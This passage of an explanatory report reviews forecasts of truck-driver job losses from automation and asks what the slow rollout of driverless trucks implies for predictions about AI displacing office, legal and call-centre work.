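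The argument about other tasks is the least convincing for long-haul work, because under the transfer-hub model depot staff can inspect and refuel the truck, and local drivers can deal with customers. The claim that long-haul drivers are a minority depends partly on definitions. The bureau's careers guide describes most *tractor-trailer* drivers as long-haul drivers, but the official category also includes drivers of dump trucks, concrete mixers and other heavy vehicles that rarely leave town. *Is the U.S. Labor Market for Truck Drivers Broken?* (Burks and Monaco, 2018) estimates that a narrower group, those who haul full trailers over long distances for hire, makes up between a sixth and a quarter of all heavy-truck drivers. On the 2025 count, that would be 340,000 to 520,000 people.

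The sociologist Steve Viscelli built an estimate from the accounts of large trucking firms. Viscelli (2018), in *Driverless?*, assumed that the transfer-hub model would win out and asked which fleets would adopt it. They would need long stretches of highway, drivers with few other duties, and enough capital to buy the trucks. For most types of freight the calculation was:

jobs at risk = revenue of large firms ÷ revenue per driver

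Large firms carrying full loads in ordinary trailers took in $30.5 billion. Dividing that revenue by $174,000 per driver gives about 175,000 jobs. The same calculation for refrigerated trailers gives 36,000, for a total of 211,000 truckload jobs.

Viscelli estimated the jobs in two other groups separately. Less-than-truckload firms, which combine several customers' shipments in one trailer, employed about 127,000 drivers. Viscelli estimated that 40% of them, or 51,000, drove between terminals rather than on local rounds. He estimated another 32,000 jobs in parcel delivery from the number of tractors that UPS and FedEx owned. These two groups add 83,000 jobs, bringing the total to 294,000.

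Summaries of the report disagree about when Viscelli expected the losses. The report gives a five-stage timeline, which Viscelli called the most aggressive realistic one. Driverless trucks might run in pilot programmes within three years, and several thousand might be at work after seven to ten years (2025 to 2028). They would largely replace long-haul truckload drivers only after 15 to 25 years (2033 to 2043). Aurora had 25 trucks operating in July 2026, well behind this timeline, but the forecast date for the main job losses is still years away.

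The 294,000 figure could be too low even if the technology works only on highways. Viscelli counted only drivers at large firms because small ones would struggle to afford the trucks. But small firms compete for the same freight, and Viscelli expected some of them to fail or sell to larger rivals, so their drivers were exposed too. Viscelli also thought that door-to-door trips, which Aurora now favours, would eliminate more jobs than any other way of using the trucks.

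Job losses on this scale would not necessarily have meant mass layoffs. Large truckload firms had an annual turnover of 95% in 2017, and in one study of more than 5,000 people hired by such a firm, half had left within about 27 weeks. A firm like that could cut its workforce quickly by not replacing drivers who quit. The 83,000 less-than-truckload and parcel drivers had more to lose. They earned about $60,000 to $69,000 a year, and turnover at less-than-truckload firms was only 7%. Viscelli thought automation might create more local driving jobs than it destroyed, though they would be poorly paid unless governments stepped in.

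In 2022 Aniruddh Mohan of Carnegie Mellon University and Parth Vaishnav of the University of Michigan published higher estimates of the work at risk, based on a federal survey of freight shipments. They used mapping software to split truck journeys of more than 150 miles into highway and local stretches, then worked out the drivers' hours on each. They counted hours instead of jobs because many truckers work for themselves, according to Axios' *Automation could send long-haul truckers driving into the sunset* (2022). If driverless trucks could run in all weather across the continental United States, up to 94% of long-haul hours would be affected. If they ran only in the Sun Belt, the warm states of the South and Southwest, the share would be about 10%, the University of Michigan reported.

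The Independent put the upper figure at up to 500,000 jobs. By the same ratio, the Sun Belt figure would be about 53,000. Aurora's current routes, which run through Texas to Phoenix, fall within the Sun Belt scenario.

Mohan and Vaishnav got a higher number than Viscelli mainly because they included freight carried by any firm, including small hauliers and companies' own fleets. Their hours also include the ten-hour rests that drivers must take on longer trips, which makes the highway share larger. They doubted Uber's prediction that new local work would make up for the lost hours, and the few drivers they interviewed were reluctant to switch to it.

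Economists have also tried to account for effects on the rest of the economy. Taylor and Waschik, in *Evaluating the impact of automation in long-haul trucking using USAGE-Hwy*, simulated the gradual automation of the long-haul fleet between 2021 and 2050. In related simulations from 2021, Waschik and colleagues had found that employment fell by 20 to 25% in for-hire trucking but by only 4 to 5% in companies' own fleets.

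### Forecasts of growth and of a shortage

While others were predicting mass job losses, the Bureau of Labor Statistics expected modest growth. It projected that the number of heavy-truck drivers, including the self-employed, would rise by about 5% between 2014 and 2024, from 1.8 million to 1.9 million. The actual figure for 2024 was 2,235,100, more than 300,000 above the projection, though the change of definition may account for part of the gap. The bureau now projects growth of 4% between 2024 and 2034.

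In 2017 the American Trucking Associations, a trade body, estimated the shortage of drivers at 50,000 and warned that it could reach about 175,000 by 2026. It reported a record shortage of 80,000 in 2021.

Many economists object to the idea of a lasting shortage because firms that cannot find enough drivers can raise pay and attract people from other jobs. Burks and Monaco tested this with national data on people entering and leaving the occupation. They found that truckers responded to pay much as economists would expect, and that nothing unusual kept newcomers out. The market had often been tight since 2003, but the persistent trouble was in long-distance truckload work. Viscelli blamed low pay and weeks away from home, which drove recruits out almost as fast as firms could train them.

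The hiring record supports the economists. Employers added hundreds of thousands of drivers in a decade while real pay rose by only about 8%, so a permanent shortage of willing workers is hard to believe. In 2017 the trade body forecast a shortage of 175,000 drivers for 2026. Drivers were scarce again by late 2026, but this followed a federal crackdown on licences that the trade body's analysts had not foreseen. No official statistic measures the shortage they meant, so their figure cannot be checked directly.

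## What does the episode show about forecasts of AI job losses?

The history of driverless trucks is good evidence that a technology can take most of a decade to go from a convincing demonstration to a small commercial service, at least when its mistakes can kill people. It is much weaker evidence about what happens to jobs once a technology works, because there have never been enough driverless trucks to find out.

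### Who cites the forecasts

By 2022 self-driving vehicles had displaced no truckers, and writers were treating the forecasts as a false alarm. Teachout (2022) reviewed *Data Driven*, a book on surveillance in long-haul trucking by the Cornell scholar Karen Levy, and concluded that almost everyone who talks about robots and work gets it wrong. In Levy's account, AI had already reached the cab, but as cameras and vests that monitor the driver. The journalist Andrew Kay wrote in *Wired* that recent years had "hardly borne out that doomy prophecy" (reprinted in NextDraft's *The Mother Load*). Kay also cited a national shortage of truckers, but that argument is weaker because economists doubt that a lasting shortage exists.

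The economist David Autor and his MIT colleagues Mindell and Reynolds used autonomous vehicles as a leading example of the promises and fears that surround robots. *Hitting the Books*, an extract from their 2022 book, describes the vehicles as high-speed industrial robots on wheels. That description suggests some caution about applying the episode to office software.

More recent arguments tend to use self-driving cars as their example. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor compare them with AlphaZero, which learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Driving systems improve through a similar loop, in which better software can handle harder roads and so collect better data. But the loop took more than two decades, because developers could expand each round only a little without endangering people. Narayanan and Kapoor call the difference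 between what a system can do and what it does dependably the "capability-reliability gap". They expect AI to transform the economy over decades.

In *The AI Labor Debate*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Tawil (2026) sorts the participants into the alarmed, the patient and the excited. The patient cite the slow progress of self-driving cars as one of their arguments. The alarmed still include truck drivers among the workers they expect to face steep competition soon.

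How far the driving precedent applies depends partly on whether AI systems improve in the laboratory or through use in the real world. *Lab vs. Life* contrasts Narayanan and Kapoor's essay with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which developers build superhuman AI largely inside a laboratory. If developers can do that, they will not have to wait years for customer feedback, as Waymo did with its cars.

### From demonstration to service

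Eight and a half years passed between Otto's beer delivery and Aurora's first driverless load. Office AI can similarly do well on some tests and still have far to go. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark uses professional tasks that take people about seven hours on average. Expert judges rated answers from GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, as good as or better than a professional's 83% of the time, according to Tawil. On the Remote Labor Index, which uses freelance projects that take a person several days, the best system tested by that month matched human work on only 4.17% of projects. Newer models have since done better, but the two results show how much AI's apparent readiness can depend on the tasks chosen.

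Office software also avoids most of what held the trucks back. It needs no lidar, backup brakes or factory, and a firm can supply it to every employee at once. A bad draft usually takes a few minutes to fix. *Cruise's collisions and adapting to AI*, written after a robotaxi and an emergency vehicle collided in San Francisco, already described language models as advancing faster than self-driving vehicles. The clearest case is programming, where leading engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic had handed almost all their coding to AI by early 2026, a few years after the first useful coding assistants.

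Fortune (2025) reported that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted a drop in white-collar employment within two to five years, even if AI progress stalled. Douglas and a colleague expected robotics to lag behind. On this view, the forecasters of 2016 were wrong about which workers would lose their jobs first, and their failed forecast about drivers should not do much to reassure office workers.

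Some office errors have serious consequences, though. If software gets one answer in a hundred wrong and nobody knows which, someone has to check all hundred. Tawil gives the example of a legal brief that a court may throw out because it cites an invented case. Firms also need time to reorganise. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor cite an estimate that this use came to only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. That figure is more than two years old, and use has grown since. The lesson from the beer delivery therefore applies best to work such as medicine and law, where a mistake can do serious harm. It applies poorly to coding, and only partly to customer service, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider far less consequential than driving.

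### Exposed jobs and lost jobs

The White House estimated that driverless trucks threatened most trucking jobs, but they have replaced hardly any. So few driverless trucks are on the road that the estimate might still turn out to be right about what they could do. The contrast therefore doesn't prove that exposure to automation does not lead to displacement, although people often take such contrasts as proof.

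Office work offers a better test, because many exposed workers already have access to AI. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Anthropic's researchers had looked for its effects. They had not found unemployment doubling from 3% to 6% in the most exposed quarter of occupations, a change their method would clearly detect.

Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, repeated the comparison with newer data in July. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why*, reports that unemployment had not risen more among workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude, the company's AI model, than among other workers. McCrory pointed out that no occupation on the federal list had all its tasks handled by Claude. Gittleman and Monaco had made much the same argument about truckers, who do more than drive.

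The evidence on young people is less reassuring. Stanford researchers found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, while older workers' employment held steady. McCrory also saw weaker hiring of young people in such jobs. Comparing unemployment by occupation can easily miss this, because graduates who have never had a job aren't counted under any occupation. McCrory's result is therefore good evidence against mass layoffs so far, but provides little evidence about first jobs that employers never advertised.

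### What headlines leave out

Newspapers still turn conditional estimates into predictions, as they did in 2016 and 2017. Mohan and Vaishnav's upper estimate of the working hours affected assumed that trucks could drive themselves nationwide in all weather. Cuthbertson (2022) ran under the headline *Self-driving trucks will leave half a million unemployed, study warns*, which left out that assumption and presented the affected hours as lost jobs.

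In September 2026 Anthropic's economists published three scenarios for the American economy in 2030, without saying how likely each was. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) gives these figures for the two more disruptive ones:

| Scenario | Share of work done by AI | Unemployment in 2030 | Fall in white-collar employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial | 12% of tasks | 4.6% | About 4% |
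| Extreme | Nearly a third | Nearly 12% | More than 20% |

The headline of Jassem (2026), *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs*, came from the extreme scenario, though it included the word "could". A headline can avoid this fault by showing the range of scenarios, as in Nolan (2026), *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*.

CBS News moved Goldman Sachs's predicted peak from 2042 to the near future, but a careless headline doesn't change how likely the forecast is to be right. Readers can learn from the trucking coverage to look up the original forecast before they believe or dismiss it.

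### Late or wrong?

Driverless trucks now carry freight in Texas, and the Goldman Sachs and Viscelli forecasts could still prove right because their dates for the main job losses are years away. The *Los Angeles Times* headline was wrong about the timing, since the decade it gave for the losses has ended.

The difference matters to anyone choosing a career. A trucker who quit in 2016 because of the headline would have given up ten years of work in a growing occupation with rising real pay. A 25-year-old who started driving that year would be 51 at the peak Goldman Sachs forecast, with years of work still ahead.

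### Call centres and other jobs that shrank

Trucking is also a convenient example for sceptics of job-loss forecasts, because machines have destroyed many jobs in other occupations. Employment and wages in hand-weaving fell sharply after the mechanised loom spread in the early nineteenth century. Even Narayanan and Kapoor accept that copywriters and translators have suffered substantial job losses from AI.

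Call centres are a closer comparison, since people have long expected AI to replace their workers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that customer support would be "totally gone", according to *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't* (Sellers, 2026). Companies have an obvious incentive to switch, as *Where will call center workers go* puts the cost of a call at $2 to $10 with a human and at pennies with an AI agent. Its author also expects extra demand to save few jobs, because customers have only so many calls to make. Yet some companies that dismissed their call-centre staff soon hired them back because, the author says, the technology was not ready.

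Call-centre employment has still started to fall. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, from October 2026, puts the number of call-centre workers worldwide at 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Of the firm's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the latest eight were lower than a year earlier.

The run of declines is long enough, after years of growth, to look like more than noise, and it coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. But the size of the fall is weak evidence of its cause, since employment in truck transportation has fallen further from its own record high and driverless trucks caused almost none of that drop. Headcount also does not measure how many calls customers made, or how many of them software answered. AI is a more plausible cause in call centres than in trucking because call centres already use it widely, but Revelio's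 figures are not enough to separate its effect from that of weak demand or older self-service systems.

Outsourcing in the Philippines employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and was still growing, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). That industry includes computing and back-office work, so it could grow even while call centres shrank worldwide. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that AI may make it easier to trade labour across borders by lowering language barriers. This could explain why jobs move from rich countries to Manila, but it would explain a fall in the worldwide total of call-centre jobs only if offshore staff also handled more calls each.

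### Dario Amodei's warning about entry-level office jobs

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the best-known current forecast of job losses from AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) paraphrased him as saying that AI "could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs" and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Amodei used nearly the same words in a January 2026 essay, writing that AI "could displace half" of such jobs over the same period.

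Others have changed the wording. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches tool to monitor jobs lost to AI systems* (2026) says Amodei warned that *all* entry-level white-collar jobs could go. eWeek mentioned only the upper unemployment figure, 20%. Amodei has also left out the conditions. He told Fox News, "Entry-level jobs will be replaced by AI systems," a remark quoted in Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO makes shocking admission about AI*.

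**Which jobs?** Axios listed technology, finance, law and consulting among the fields at risk, but gave no count and no definition of "entry-level". The unemployment figures allow a rough check:

extra unemployed people = labour force × rise in the unemployment rate

The American labour force is about 170 million, and unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026. A rise to 10% would add about 10 million unemployed people, and a rise to 20% about 27 million. If all of them came from the lost half of entry-level office jobs, there would have to be about 20 million such jobs to begin with in the first case and 54 million in the second. Since 54 million is nearly a third of the labour force, unemployment of 20% implies losses well beyond junior office staff.

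The forecast has not failed, because the period it covers, counted from the interview, runs from May 2026 to May 2030. But the deadline may be moving, and readers can't hold a forecaster to a date that keeps changing. Counted from the essay, the deadline would be January 2031. In late November 2026, *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* (Puri, 2026) still put it five years away, which would make it November 2031.

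In the essay, Amodei expected AI to be as capable as humans in all areas within two years, by about January 2028. Fortune (2026) explained that he limited the predicted loss to half because this ability would take time to spread through society. He also did not expect new jobs to make up for the losses. A policy paper from Anthropic makes the more guarded claim that retraining and help with finding work may not be enough to restore full employment if AI becomes a general substitute for human labour across most of the economy.

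Axios described a sequence in which models match people at more and more tasks, and employers then stop creating jobs, stop replacing people who leave, and finally replace those who remain. This explains more about how jobs would be lost than the *Los Angeles Times* headline did. The weaker hiring of young workers fits the early steps, though it could have other causes.

The sequence leaves out demand, as the International Transport Forum's calculation did for freight:

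staff needed = work customers want ÷ work each person can do

Amodei took up this point in May 2026, saying that if AI automates 90% of a job, people will concentrate on the other 10% and become about ten times as productive. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, connects the remark with the Jevons paradox, named after a nineteenth-century economist who observed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. But if each lawyer can do ten times the work, the number of lawyers stays the same only if clients want ten times as much of it. Tawil doubts that companies would go to court twice as often if legal services cost half as much. Uber and the International Transport Forum disagreed about truckers for the same reason: they differed on how much demand would grow.

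Amodei added that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies and might cause major disruption before the economy could adjust. In June he argued that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". The following month McCrory, his head of economics, made the narrower forecast that AI would not noticeably raise American unemployment by July 2027.
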